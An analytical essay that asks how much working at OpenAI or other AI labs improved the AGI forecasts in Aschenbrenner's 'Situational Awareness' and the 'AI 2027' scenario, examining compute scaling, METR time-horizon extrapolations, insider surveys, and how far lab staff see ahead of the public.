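Forecasting AGI from growth in compute requires knowing how compute affects ability. Aschenbrenner writes that models get "predictably, reliably" better with each order of magnitude (OOM), and for some measures this is well documented. OpenAI's GPT-4 announcement, for example, showed performance on coding problems improving smoothly across six OOMs of compute. But nobody had a graph of how the ability to do an AI researcher's job changes with effective compute. For that, Aschenbrenner relies on comparing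 models to schoolchildren, and he admits that such comparisons are "difficult and flawed".

OpenAI's private data could hardly have filled the gap in June 2024. According to the table in "Situational Awareness", the largest clusters that year were about 1 OOM larger than GPT-4's. No lab could yet build a model 5 OOMs beyond GPT-4, so nobody had seen one. An employee might have seen early results from the next model, which would have helped in judging whether progress was continuing but would have added only one point to the curve.

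Public estimates of how much more compute was needed varied widely. Aschenbrenner's chapter links to Dwarkesh Patel's *Will scaling work*, a staged debate between a Believer and a Skeptic. The Skeptic estimates, from what he calls "handwavy scaling curves", that training an AI able to write a scientific paper would take 10³⁵ operations. That is 9 to 10 orders of magnitude more than GPT-4, while Aschenbrenner's best guess for a similar ability is 5. Better algorithms might reduce the requirement, and Patel gives the number to a character who is arguing one side. Still, two people who moved in the same circles and read the same papers could differ by a factor of 10,000 or more on the compute required.

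The count of 5 OOMs also leaves out unhobbling, which he expects to turn a chatbot into an agent able to work alone for weeks. He has some public evidence that unhobbling helps. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that the original GPT-4 base model completed 5% of a set of agentic tasks, the released version 20%, and a version with better tools and further training nearly 40%. But these gains don't convert neatly into OOMs. One critic objected that his OOMs had become an abstract unit that nobody could measure, and another reader replied that computing operations are perfectly measurable. They were talking about different parts of the forecast, since the compute can be measured but the ability of an "agent-coworker" was his own projection. Axios noted at the time that he relied on "lots of speculation and projection", and Kannegieter thought the assumptions behind his AGI claim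 needed more scrutiny. Both remarks apply more to his expectations for unhobbling than to the arithmetic behind the 5 OOMs.

### The data wall

The only bullish insider Aschenbrenner quotes on the shortage of text is Amodei, who offered his guess on Patel's podcast. He qualifies everything else about what the labs were doing with "rumored" or "purportedly". An OpenAI employee may well have known more about the company's experiments with synthetic data (text that models generate for training), but if Aschenbrenner did, he left it out.

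The size of the training data shortage was public knowledge. Under the Chinchilla rule, training data should grow with the square root of compute, so a run with 1,000 times GPT-4's compute needs about 30 times as much text. Labs can reuse text, but "Situational Awareness" cites academic work finding that the benefit falls to almost nothing after 16 repetitions. Patel's Skeptic expected the labs to run out of high-quality language data within a year.

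Outsiders soon estimated the supply of training data without help from the labs. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* put the unique text on the indexed web at about 500 trillion words. After allowing for repetition, differences in quality, and images, video and audio, Epoch AI expected the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens by 2030. Even the low end of that range would allow a training run about 3,000 times the size of GPT-4's, which is more than the 1,000-fold increase in compute that Aschenbrenner considered plausible for 2027.

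A careful outsider could therefore reach much the same conclusion as the bullish insiders and show the reasoning. However, the estimate does not show that the additional data would be as useful as what the labs had already used. Aschenbrenner complains that most of the internet is rubbish and says that data constraints put "large error bars either way" on the forecast, which suggests that private experiments had not settled the matter for him.

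### Lab security and stories from friends

The disclaimer fits least well in the *Lock Down the Labs* chapter of Situational Awareness, which argues that AI companies protect their secrets badly. Aschenbrenner has good public sources for part of this argument. Google DeepMind's safety framework rated the company's security at level 0 on a scale from 0 to 4, where level 3 would be enough to defend against North Korea. American prosecutors had charged a Google employee with stealing AI code, allegedly by copying it into Apple Notes and saving it as PDFs. Aschenbrenner also recommends a report by the research institute RAND on protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model.

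Aschenbrenner gives no such sources for his description of daily life at the labs. He writes that thousands of people have access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal barriers. He also says that staff "gabber at parties", that passers-by can look through the office windows, and that when security comes up, people at the labs agree that "of course, we'll all be in a bunker" and smirk. Much of this reads like the testimony of someone who was there, and he had already written a memo about OpenAI's security while he worked for the company. The term "field knowledge" describes this only loosely. He was certainly in a position to know about OpenAI, though less so about "the labs" in general, and his dismissal gave him a grievance that bears on how far his account can be trusted.

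Other claims reached him second-hand. Friends told him that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had emailed nearly everyone named on Google's Gemini paper to offer them senior jobs. Any of those people could confirm or deny this. A "high-level security expert" told him that if stealing AGI were China's top priority, China would probably succeed even after a lab's private crash programme, and that reducing the risk below 10% would take something like a government project. Readers can't assess this claim because they don't know who the expert is or how the expert reached the estimate.

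These stories support his argument for secrecy and government control but don't affect his forecast of when AGI will arrive. One passage does concern that forecast. In the first chapter, he writes that researchers are "purportedly" trying synthetic data, self-play (training a system by having it compete against itself) and reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good results). In the security chapter, he writes that the labs are "furiously at work" on the same methods and will develop the main breakthroughs for AGI in the next 12 to 24 months. He cites nothing new to justify the firmer wording. It may reflect something he knew, or he may have cared less about hedging when he wanted to alarm people about theft.

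### Test-time compute

Events later in 2024 offer a sharper test of whether the essay used non-public information. Situational Awareness contains a long passage on test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while working on an answer. GPT-4 could make good use of only a few hundred tokens of reasoning on a problem. Aschenbrenner assumes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, so a few hundred tokens are like a few minutes of thought, and millions are like months. He counts the difference as four orders of magnitude.

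Aschenbrenner estimates what the extra thinking might be worth using Jones's finding that a program playing Hex could make up for 1 OOM less training with about 1.2 OOMs more computation during play. At that rate, 4 OOMs more thinking would replace about 3 OOMs of training, roughly the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4. He doesn't claim that language models will follow the same rule. He thinks that achieving the gain might take only "a small amount of RL" (reinforcement learning) to teach a model to correct its errors, make plans and search for solutions.

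On September 12, 2024, three months after Aschenbrenner published "Situational Awareness", OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI reported that the model learned to recognise and correct its mistakes, and that it did better when it had more time to think. This closely resembles what the essay described, and Aschenbrenner had left OpenAI only that April.

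However, every part of the idea had public precedents, and he cites most of them. Researchers had shown by early 2022 that models solve more problems when they write out their steps. Minerva's 64 attempts per problem were a simple way to gain accuracy from extra computation. DeepMind's AlphaGo had become superhuman at Go by learning from human games and then playing millions of games against itself, and he calls finding an equivalent for language models a key research problem. He complains that models don't think before they speak, but adds in a footnote that "people are working on this" and links to *Quiet-STaR*, a March 2024 paper on training a language model to generate reasoning before it predicts the next words.

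In November 2023, Reuters also reported that OpenAI had a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"), which some staff thought might be a breakthrough in the search for AGI. Reuters's source said the system could solve certain math problems at the level of grade-school students if it had vast computing resources, though Reuters could not verify this. Anyone who read the report and the published papers could suspect that OpenAI was trying to improve reasoning by devoting more compute to it.

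Goldman's way of weighing an expert's agreement also applies to this passage, which is evidence that Aschenbrenner knew about o1 only to the extent that he was more likely to write it if he knew than if he didn't. An informed outsider could have written it from the public record, and someone who did know might have avoided the subject for fear of breaking his confidentiality agreement. Both possibilities weaken the evidence. He gives no experimental result, product name or release date that would point to private knowledge, and his wording ("might merely be", "perhaps") suggests he was proposing an idea.

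The text doesn't show why Aschenbrenner picked this idea out of the many in circulation. Published papers describe dozens of promising methods, most of which come to nothing. Seeing one work inside a lab, or just seeing which projects excited the best researchers, would help a great deal in choosing. If that happened, his job improved the forecast without putting any confidential facts in the essay. He may also have chosen the idea on its merits. Settling the question would require OpenAI's records of what he had access to, or his own account of where the idea came from.

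### The document that cost him his job

Aschenbrenner's dispute with OpenAI concerns the safety document he shared with outside researchers, not the essay. In a June 2024 podcast interview, he told Patel that the document was a set of ideas about the preparation, safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI. He said he had checked it for sensitive material before sharing it and had removed the internal version's reference to a future computing cluster. When he asked what was confidential in the rest, he said, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

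He replied that this planning horizon was no secret. OpenAI had announced the Superalignment team in July 2023 with the public goal of solving the main technical problems of controlling superintelligence within four years, or by mid-2027. It also said that superintelligence could arrive this decade. His point is reasonable, but a deadline for solving a safety problem is not quite the same as a date for AGI. An internal document that named 2027 or 2028 would have been more specific than the announcement, so he and OpenAI could have sincerely disagreed about whether the line was confidential. An outsider would need to see the document and the company's rules on sharing research at the time to judge who was right.

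If his account is accurate, the disputed secret was very close to the headline claim of the essay he published two months after his dismissal. The overlap is less damning than it sounds, because the line would show only that some people at OpenAI were preparing for AGI on that schedule, which he could have learned there and which the company's public statements already hinted at. A safety team has good reason to prepare for an early date even if it thinks a later one is more likely, so the line was poor evidence of when AGI would arrive, whether or not it was secret.

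## What did experience at OpenAI add to "AI 2027"?

"AI 2027" says in its introduction that it was informed by "trend extrapolations, wargames, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI, and previous forecasting successes". Kokotajlo was the only co-author who had worked at OpenAI, and the list doesn't show how much that experience, or any other item, contributed.

Aschenbrenner at least told readers what kinds of sources he used. AI Futures Project does not say whether its team used confidential information, either on the page describing its team and methods or in the two supplements that explain the scenario's dates. Readers can still work out a lot for themselves, because the supplements give a reason for nearly every number.

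### Where the date came from

In *50*, an episode of the AXRP podcast (Filan, 2026), Lifland said he wrote the first draft in early 2024 with a little help from Kokotajlo, who may still have been at OpenAI then. He said Larsen joined around the middle of that year, and Dean worked part-time, mainly on computing power and security. Kokotajlo, he said, had the overall vision and contributed much of the high-level narrative.

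The story's date was also close to Kokotajlo's median estimate when the team started writing. His estimate had moved somewhat later by the time they published, but shifting the whole story by a year would have taken a lot of work, so they made few changes. Lifland told Filan that the team finished the forecasts of timelines and takeoff (the speed of progress once AI automates coding) later, and that these forecasts mainly explain its reasoning. The forecast of computing power came earlier and went more or less directly into the story.

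Lifland recalls two reasons why Kokotajlo expected AGI around 2027. Kokotajlo thought that models were already very good at most things except long tasks, where they have to notice mistakes, change approach and keep making progress. Because the labs had not yet trained models much on such tasks, he thought a few more orders of magnitude of that training might be enough. He also thought that models would reach the top score on every existing benchmark by 2027 or even 2026, after which there would be no benchmark trend to extrapolate.

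Anyone could check the claim about benchmarks by plotting published scores, but the claim about training is harder to check because labs do not publish how much computing power they use to train models to work alone. Someone at OpenAI might have had a better idea of the amount, although any user who gave GPT-4 a long task in early 2024 could see that it needed more of this training. If inside knowledge influenced the date, it most likely did so through this claim, but Lifland doesn't trace the claim to anything Kokotajlo saw at the company.

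### Extending METR's trend

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) wrote *Timelines Forecast*, the supplement on when the superhuman coder will arrive, with forecasters from the company FutureSearch. Kokotajlo was not an author. Nikola Jurkovic was at Harvard and a part-time intern at METR. *Timelines Forecast* defines a superhuman coder as a system that would let a company use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 agents for every research engineer it has, with each agent doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

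Lifland and Jurkovic extrapolated from METR's measurements of time horizon, which is how long a task can be, measured by the time a skilled human needs, for a model to complete it at a given success rate. They started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a public model that could do 15-minute tasks 80% of the time. METR had found that horizons doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025, and about every 3.5 months from 2024 on, though the faster rate was based on few data points. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months.

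METR's data do not show how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs, so Lifland and Jurkovic had to guess. Lifland guessed 10 years of work, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years, and Jurkovic guessed 1.5 months. They also had to guess whether the horizon would start doubling faster. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay the same, 45% that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and 10% that progress would slow down.

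A short calculation shows how much depends on these guesses. Ten working years are 20,000 hours, which is 80,000 times as long as 15 minutes, or about 16.3 doublings. One and a half working months are 240 hours, which takes about 9.9 doublings. Counting from March 2025 and ignoring the model's other adjustments, the required horizon arrives on these dates:

| Horizon needed | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
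|---|---|---|
| 10 working years | Spring 2031 | Spring 2028 |
| 1.5 working months | Late 2028 | August 2027 |

So the same public measurements are compatible with dates nearly four years apart. Both authors got a median of 2027 from the full model, partly because of the assumption that AI would speed up AI research.

Confidential information could have improved one small adjustment. METR tests public models, so Lifland and Jurkovic subtract an estimate of how far ahead the labs' unreleased models are. Their median is 1.2 months, with a range from about a week to six months. Even six months changes the date much less than their disagreement about the required horizon does. They also don't seem to have had private information about this lead. In a footnote about it, they mention a rumour that GPT-4 came out seven months after its initial training, but OpenAI had already published that in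 its technical report.

The team published its code, which turned out to matter more than any adjustment for secrecy. In May 2025 Lifland revised the model after suggestions from Peter Johnson, who was not an author. Lifland's median from this method moved from August 2027 to February 2029, mostly because the new version accounted better for diminishing returns to research. In December 2025 the team disclosed a bug that had exaggerated the early speedups from AI and shifted a median by about nine months.

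### Starting from RE-Bench

Lifland puts significantly more weight on the supplement's other method, which starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with objective scoring. The median person scores 0.66 after eight hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached about 0.6 when allowed repeated attempts. Lifland and Jurkovic consider the benchmark saturated when models score 1.5, roughly what they think the best human could achieve. They fit an S-shaped curve to past high scores, assuming a ceiling of about 2, and the curve reaches 1.5 in 2026.

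A system that can do this still cannot replace an engineer, so they add time for what it would be missing. They measure each gap in months of progress at the 2024 rate. Lifland's median estimates are:

- 18 months to handle tasks that take people about a month
- 3 months to work in very large codebases
- 6 months to manage without tests and clear instructions
- 1.4 months to run several connected projects
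- 1.7 months to specialise in a lab's own projects
- 6.9 months to become fast and cheap enough
- 5.5 months for anything they had overlooked

These add up to about 43 months, Jurkovic's to about 33, and FutureSearch's to about 75. The model's results differ from these sums because it combines whole ranges and lets progress speed up. Some of the numbers draw on published prices and METR's data, but most are judgements.

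A former lab employee's knowledge should be most useful for estimating how long specialisation takes, the step from general software projects to the exact projects that AGI companies pursue. Neither Lifland nor Jurkovic cites anyone's experience at OpenAI for this estimate. Lifland estimates 1.7 months because the step feels a little harder than running parallel projects. Jurkovic estimates 0.4 months because he believes companies can already adapt models to internal tasks without much difficulty.

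After considering both methods and outside factors such as geopolitics, Lifland gave a median of 2030 for the superhuman coder, Jurkovic gave 2028 and FutureSearch gave 2033. All three considered 2027 quite possible, but the scenario's date is earlier than the median given by anyone who worked on the supplement.

### What people at the labs supplied

Kokotajlo's connections are much easier to see in the takeoff forecast. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assume that a superhuman coder exists in March 2027 and estimate how long it will take to reach superintelligence from there. They note that, to the extent the forecast represents one person's view, it is closer to Kokotajlo's.

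They divide the path into steps and estimate how many years each would take if human researchers did all the work with a fixed supply of computers. They then estimate how many times faster the research would go with AI, which they call the AI R&D progress multiplier. Suppose a step would take humans *H* years and the multiplier rises exponentially from *A* to *B* as the work proceeds. The time it takes is then:

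*T* = *H* × (1 − *A*/*B*) / (*A* × ln(*B*/*A*))

"AI 2027" uses *H* = 19, *A* = 25 and *B* = 250 for the step from an AI that matches the best human researcher (though faster and in many copies) to one that is vastly better. The formula gives 0.3 years, the same as the simulation's median. Getting from there to superintelligence would take humans 95 years, but with multipliers of 250 to 2,000 it takes about two months. The 95-year estimate is extremely uncertain, with an 80% range of 2.4 years to a million years.

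Kokotajlo and Lifland based the multiplier of 25 on what researchers told them. They first listed the ways such an AI would speed up research and multiplied the speedups together, which gave 417. They decided this felt too high and preferred two methods based on surveys, which gave 26 and 24.

Both of those methods use a survey of friends. Between November 2024 and March 2025, eight current or former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind estimated how much faster research would go if everyone at their company was as good as the best person there, rather than the median person. The median answer was 6.25 times. Real companies already employ some of their best people, so the forecast assumes that half of this gain, on a multiplicative scale, is still available. This gives a factor of 2.5, the square root of 6.25.

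These friends were in a position to know how much their colleagues differ, but they had never seen a company staffed entirely by its best researchers, so their answer is an informed guess. Readers can't identify the eight people or repeat the survey with them, and friends of the authors may share their outlook. However, asking insiders made the forecast faster by only about a month on this question. The authors had guessed 4 before they saw the answers. Using 4 would lower the factor from 2.5 to 2 and, if the later multiplier fell in proportion, would lengthen the 19-year step from about three and a half months to four and a half.

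In another survey, in March 2024, other researchers asked five current or former lab employees to imagine 30 copies of everyone at their company working 30 times as fast. Their estimates of the overall speedup ranged from 1.5 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this because they were forecasting only progress from software, then multiplied it by the 2.5 from their friends to get about 25.

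"AI 2027" also uses a Twitter poll with 185 responses and a Slack poll of six safety researchers. From these it estimates that a researcher with a tenth of the computing power would work at 40% of the normal speed, and one with a thirtieth at 22%. The formula printed for the second figure gives 26%. Correcting this would raise one intermediate multiplier from about 7 to 8, a small change compared with the other uncertainties. Readers can find this error without inside access, but they can't tell whether researchers at a frontier lab would really work at 40% speed with a tenth of the computing power.

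Some of the forecast also reads like knowledge gained from working in a lab. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe a lab where one big training run takes most of the computing power, small teams share the rest, and even medium-sized experiments commonly run overnight with nobody watching. They cite no source for this, and it could come from Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI or from the friends they consulted. The claim about unwatched experiments supports part of their estimate that a superhuman coder would make research five times as fast, since AI systems could monitor the experiments and stop failing ones early. Any researcher at another lab could confirm or dispute the description.

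The main inputs to the two supplements come from these places:

| Input | Estimate | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Starting time horizon | 15 minutes | METR's published data |
| Doubling time | 4.5 months | METR's published data, weighted by the authors |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years (Lifland) or 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | Authors' judgement |
| Date when models saturate RE-Bench | 2026 on the fitted curve | Published scores and an assumed ceiling |
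| Gaps after RE-Bench | About 33 to 75 months in total | Judgement, with some public data |
| Lead of unreleased models | 1.2 months | Authors' judgement |
| Speedup from a superhuman coder | 5 times | Authors' judgement, with an unsourced account of lab work |
| Gain from making everyone as good as the best | 2.5 times | Survey of eight current or former lab staff |
| Speedup from many fast copies of everyone | About 5 times | Survey of five current or former lab staff |
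| Speed with a tenth of the computing power | 40% | Informal polls, adjusted by the authors |

Kokotajlo's years at OpenAI probably also shaped how the companies behave in the story. An employee of OpenBrain, the fictional leading lab, quits after the company plays down warnings about its AI, and leaks a memo to the *New York Times*. Kokotajlo had himself left OpenAI and criticised it in that newspaper. His experience makes him a better judge of whether such a scene is realistic, but helps little in predicting when it might happen. A separate objection, which doesn't concern what he knew, is that OpenAI's outlook also shaped the scenario in ways the team didn't notice.

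### Wargames and reviewers

The "wargames" are tabletop exercises in which 8 to 14 people spend four hours playing out the development of AGI. AI Futures Project has run more than 30 of them, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have taken part alongside congressional staffers and journalists. The wargames draw on lab employees' sense of what their companies would do, a kind of inside knowledge that Kokotajlo did not have to supply himself.

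However, each exercise begins in April 2027 with a superhuman coder already built and stolen by China, so the players' choices can't show whether such a system will exist by then. They may show a forecaster options he would have missed, such as a government seizing a lab, but players know they are in a game and usually have only a few hours for decisions that would really take months. Anyone can ask the team to run an exercise, or run their own, and see whether other players make similar choices.

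The effect of feedback is harder to assess. Hundreds of people reviewed the text, and the acknowledgements name many of them, including Miles Brundage and Steven Adler, who both used to work at OpenAI, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims that AGI is near. The list shows that people with very different views had a chance to object, but it doesn't show what they objected to, whether the team agreed, or whether the reviewers endorsed the final text.

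The team also offered $100 to anyone who found an error and at least $250 to anyone who changed its mind on an important forecast. Reviewers responding to these offers don't need a connection to the team, and they can give their reasons in public, as Johnson did with suggestions for the timelines model.

### A forecast from before OpenAI

Kokotajlo's best-known forecasting success came before he had any inside access to OpenAI. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, he posted *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), his attempt to describe the future year by year as realistically as he could. He wrote a story for 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that story were true, and continued this way to 2026.

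One passage predicts that by 2025 making models bigger would no longer be exciting, because developers would be running them longer in "bureaucracies" before they answered. He meant arrangements in which models write notes to themselves, call on other models and check one another's work. This resembles the reasoning models and AI agents that companies were selling by 2025, and it anticipates Aschenbrenner's discussion of test-time compute three years later.

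Kokotajlo also predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. A reader who checked the prediction pointed to xAI's Grok-2, which was trained that year with about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That figure is close to the prediction for a forecast made three years ahead.

Other predictions failed. He expected AI propaganda and censorship to divide the internet until political groups used separate technology, and he expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024. In an interview for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), he accepted that he had basically missed on propaganda, though he was unsure how large its hidden effects might be. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* adds some errors of timing. For example, he expected AI to beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in late 2022.

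*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) is the fullest scoring and covers 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024. By its yearly counts, 19 were correct, 9 were ambiguous or partly correct, and 7 were wrong. The post's total row lists 8 and 6 for the last two categories, which would make only 33 predictions. The share of fully correct predictions fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024, as expected when each year builds on the one before. The grader spent about an hour, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Lifland. This makes the scoring less independent than it looks, but the individual correct predictions are easy to verify without it.

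When Collier asked how he had done it, Kokotajlo said he was "reasoning through the implications of the technology that was already available". He had also looked at public work by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and extended the trend in model size. He thinks he was somewhat lucky to get the exact years right.

This record is a good reason to take his judgement seriously, but it isn't evidence that his later access was valuable, because he made the predictions before he had it. If anything, it shows how well someone could predict using public information. Working at OpenAI may have made him a better forecaster, but testing that would require comparing his forecasts from before and after he joined, on questions of similar difficulty.

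The success of the 2021 essay is only partial evidence for the accuracy of "AI 2027". When Collier asked Kokotajlo how much it should increase her trust in him, he answered "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". He explained that the newer scenario covers fewer years but more technological change, including AI systems that redesign themselves. People also remember the 2021 essay partly because it turned out well, and hear much less about failed forecasts from the same period.

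### What changed the forecasts later

Public measurements had already changed Lifland's forecast before "AI 2027" came out. He told Filan that his median for AGI was in the mid-2030s a year before publication, and that it moved to around 2031 after METR released its time-horizon results and he worked through a simple extrapolation of them. His revised models in May 2025 showed that better modelling of the same data could also move a forecast later.

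At the end of 2025 the team replaced both forecasts with a new combined model. It tracks the growth of time horizons against effective compute instead of the calendar, so predicted progress slows if investment does. Lifland now gives a 90% chance that successive doublings will get easier, up from 45%. He explained to Filan that an AI better than people at every task should eventually have an unlimited time horizon, and that long tasks share many of the same skills. Anyone can examine these arguments, and he admits he set the strength of the effect largely by intuition.

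In April 2026 the team moved its forecasts earlier again. According to gentic.news' *AI-2027 Authors Accelerate AGI Timelines, Citing Rapid Progress in Agentic Coding*, Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The Automated Coder milestone is reached when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The team said that AI agents had improved at coding faster than it expected over the previous three to five months. It called METR's trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding, despite its flaws. The stated reasons did not depend on a source inside a lab, since METR publishes its results and many people had used the coding agents.

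Kokotajlo still hears from people at the labs. He told Collier that someone at OpenAI believed the product teams were training ChatGPT to keep users and sell them better subscriptions. He mentioned this inside report while reconsidering his failed prediction about propaganda, but it left him unsure.

The August 2026 update gave such reports a more natural role. The team added a model based on uplift, meaning how much AI already speeds up AI research, and each author chose how to weight three methods of predicting the Automated Coder. The team also changed its takeoff model to allow for the training needed before software improvements take effect, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. That change came from reasoning about the process and didn't require leaked information. The team also judged that events were moving at about 70% to 90% of the pace "AI 2027" had predicted. Readers can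 make the same comparison wherever the scenario gives dated milestones.

Uplift is harder for outsiders to measure than a time horizon, because the research that AI is supposed to speed up happens inside the labs. In late 2024 the team asked four frontier researchers, who estimated that AI was making their companies' overall research about 1.1 to 1.2 times as fast. Employees can observe how they and their colleagues use AI, but they must still guess how quickly the company would have progressed without it.

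## How far ahead of the public do people inside a lab see?

People who work at a lab find out what its next model can do before the public does. The internal lead is the time between a lab having a capability and the public learning of it. Once that time has passed, readers have the same evidence as a former employee, so an insider credential adds less to a forecast when the lead is short.

### Dated cases

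OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* states that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. OpenAI released the model about seven months later, in March 2023, after what Fortune (2023) described as six months of fine-tuning for safety and ease of use. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) also reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before release. ChatGPT came out during that period with a weaker model, GPT-3.5. Some OpenAI employees therefore had a real advantage in making forecasts at the end of 2022, because they already had a considerably better model than the one by which the public was judging AI.

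OpenAI may have had a longer lead on reasoning models. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders estimate it at ten months, from November 2023, when the Q* project already existed, to September 2024, when OpenAI released o1. The starting point is uncertain, because Q* may have been well short of o1 at that stage. The project was not fully secret either, since Reuters had reported on it, but only staff working on it could see whether the method was succeeding.

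In 2026, Anthropic published evaluation results for Claude Mythos Preview without releasing the model. According to Buck and Anders, it did so one month after staff began using the model. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an outsider's analysis of those results, notes that Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that would each take a human expert more than 40 hours. The author therefore guesses that the model's time horizon is longer than 40 hours, but warns that all the numbers are extremely uncertain. Anthropic's employees had the same three results, plus a month of using the model at work.

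In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Mathematicians can judge the proofs without access to the model. But the manuscripts don't show when OpenAI's staff first knew the model could write them, so outsiders can't work out from the manuscripts alone how far ahead of the public the staff were.

Anthropic held other models back from release for longer. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR investigated the company's research from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published its report on November 5. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models from the report, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July and the other two between August and October. When METR published its report, Anthropic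 had therefore had Model 2 for at least three months without releasing it.

The gap between insiders and the public is wider than release dates suggest, because a lab can also use a released model in ways that customers cannot. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) therefore distinguishes unreleased models from "internally deployed" ones, which do privileged work inside a lab, such as AI research, whether or not the public can use them. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a rough estimate that AI companies run their models with 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users. Staff who watch thousands of agents work on a research problem learn things that a subscriber with the same model does not.

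### How long is the lead usually?

Nobody seems to have systematically measured how far ahead people inside labs see. Buck and Anders guess about 2.5 months. Buck imagined choosing between a job at a frontier lab, with all its private information, and a crystal ball showing him everything he would otherwise know *n* months from now, and estimated the *n* at which he would be indifferent. The lab employees he asked gave a similar median, and he would like someone to run a proper survey.

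Buck's figure understates the gap for readers without his contacts, because he talks to lab researchers all the time and hears rumours that never reach the public. He was also asking how useful the information would be for making AI go well, not how much it would improve a predicted date. Still, his number is close to the 1.2 months that Lifland and Jurkovic assumed in their timelines forecast for the lead of unreleased models.

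Buck gives several reasons for putting the number so low. Competition pushes labs to release models soon after they finish testing them. Employees learn private facts mainly about their own company, and the company hides some of those from most of its staff. He thinks a technical employee closes more than half the gap in knowledge between a well-connected outsider and the chief executive. Insiders also get surprised. The public reaction to ChatGPT astonished the people who built it, and employees of American labs did not expect the Chinese company DeepSeek to produce a model as good as its V3.

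He expects the lead to shrink for a while and then perhaps to grow. If one lab pulls well ahead because its AI systems are speeding up its research, it will be under less pressure to release its best models. Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question in interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release. One participant predicted that labs would train a large model, keep it, and use it to teach the cheaper models they sell. Others pointed to pressures against secrecy, including the need for revenue, leaks, and a culture of boasting about capabilities.

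Anthropic's three unreleased models fit the prediction of longer leads, though a few months at one company is weak evidence for a trend. Even a constant lead would matter more if progress sped up. If the pace doubled, a 2.5-month lead would represent as much progress as a five-month lead did before.

Outsiders have little means of tracking any of this. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal models, calls part of its description speculative because so little information gets out. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that the gap matters for forecasting because a lab's choices about how to use its best systems in research help determine which products exist later, and when. California's law SB 53 requires companies to report every three months on the risks of internally deployed models, but those reports go to a state emergency office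 rather than the public.

### What employees know besides test scores

METR's investigation gives a good idea of how much a lab knows about itself. According to METR's summary, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic shared the benchmark scores of unreleased models, historical data on the efficiency of its algorithms, the computing power it used for training, and the number of staff on each kind of work. It also shared its spending on running AI agents and a forecast of how a future model would perform. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. In a few cases, Anthropic judged the information too sensitive to share even with METR.

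Some knowledge of training methods would have helped a forecaster. Buck and Anders report that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them. A lab that knows how to get a better model from the same chips has reason to expect faster progress than the public trend. In general, though, Buck considers algorithms the least important kind of inside knowledge. He thinks it matters more to know how labs train models to behave well and how their managers respond to signs of trouble. That knowledge is much more relevant to whether AI will be safe than to when it will arrive.

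Disappointing results are as useful for forecasting as successes, but outsiders are less likely to hear of them because a lab has little reason to announce that an expensive training run failed. Buck thinks OpenAI's staff knew long before everyone else that more reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks would not by itself produce massive gains. An outsider who saw only the successful products could easily have been too optimistic about that method.

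People inside a lab also learn its spending plans before the public does. Aschenbrenner had to cite a press report for the rumoured $100 billion cluster. Someone on OpenAI's infrastructure team would presumably have known how firm the plan was, and its firmness affects how long the growth in computing power can continue. But such a plan can fall through if money, chips or electricity run short, so even an accurate report of it is weak evidence that a cluster four years away will be built.

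One reader who replied to Buck and Anders thought they had overlooked early ideas. People inside a lab often work on an approach for years before the lab knows whether it will succeed. Many such ideas fail, but the reader found them a much better guide than Twitter discussion. This supports the suspicion that Aschenbrenner's time at OpenAI helped him pick out test-time compute from the many ideas then in print.

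Employees can also watch AI change their own work. In a comment on *The AI explosion might never happen*, someone who then worked at OpenAI wrote that tools such as Copilot and ChatGPT were "barely, but noticeably" speeding up AI research. The commenter was in a position to know that. The commenter also described a clear path to automating more and more of the research, but this is a forecast, and having watched colleagues use ChatGPT is much weaker evidence for it than for the current speedup.

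Even broad access to a lab can leave an observer uncertain about its future progress. METR found no major obstacle that would stop Anthropic's progress over the following 12 months, but it is not confident in that finding. Its view of possible obstacles changed several times as it received more detailed information. An employee who sees only one team's work has more reason to be cautious.

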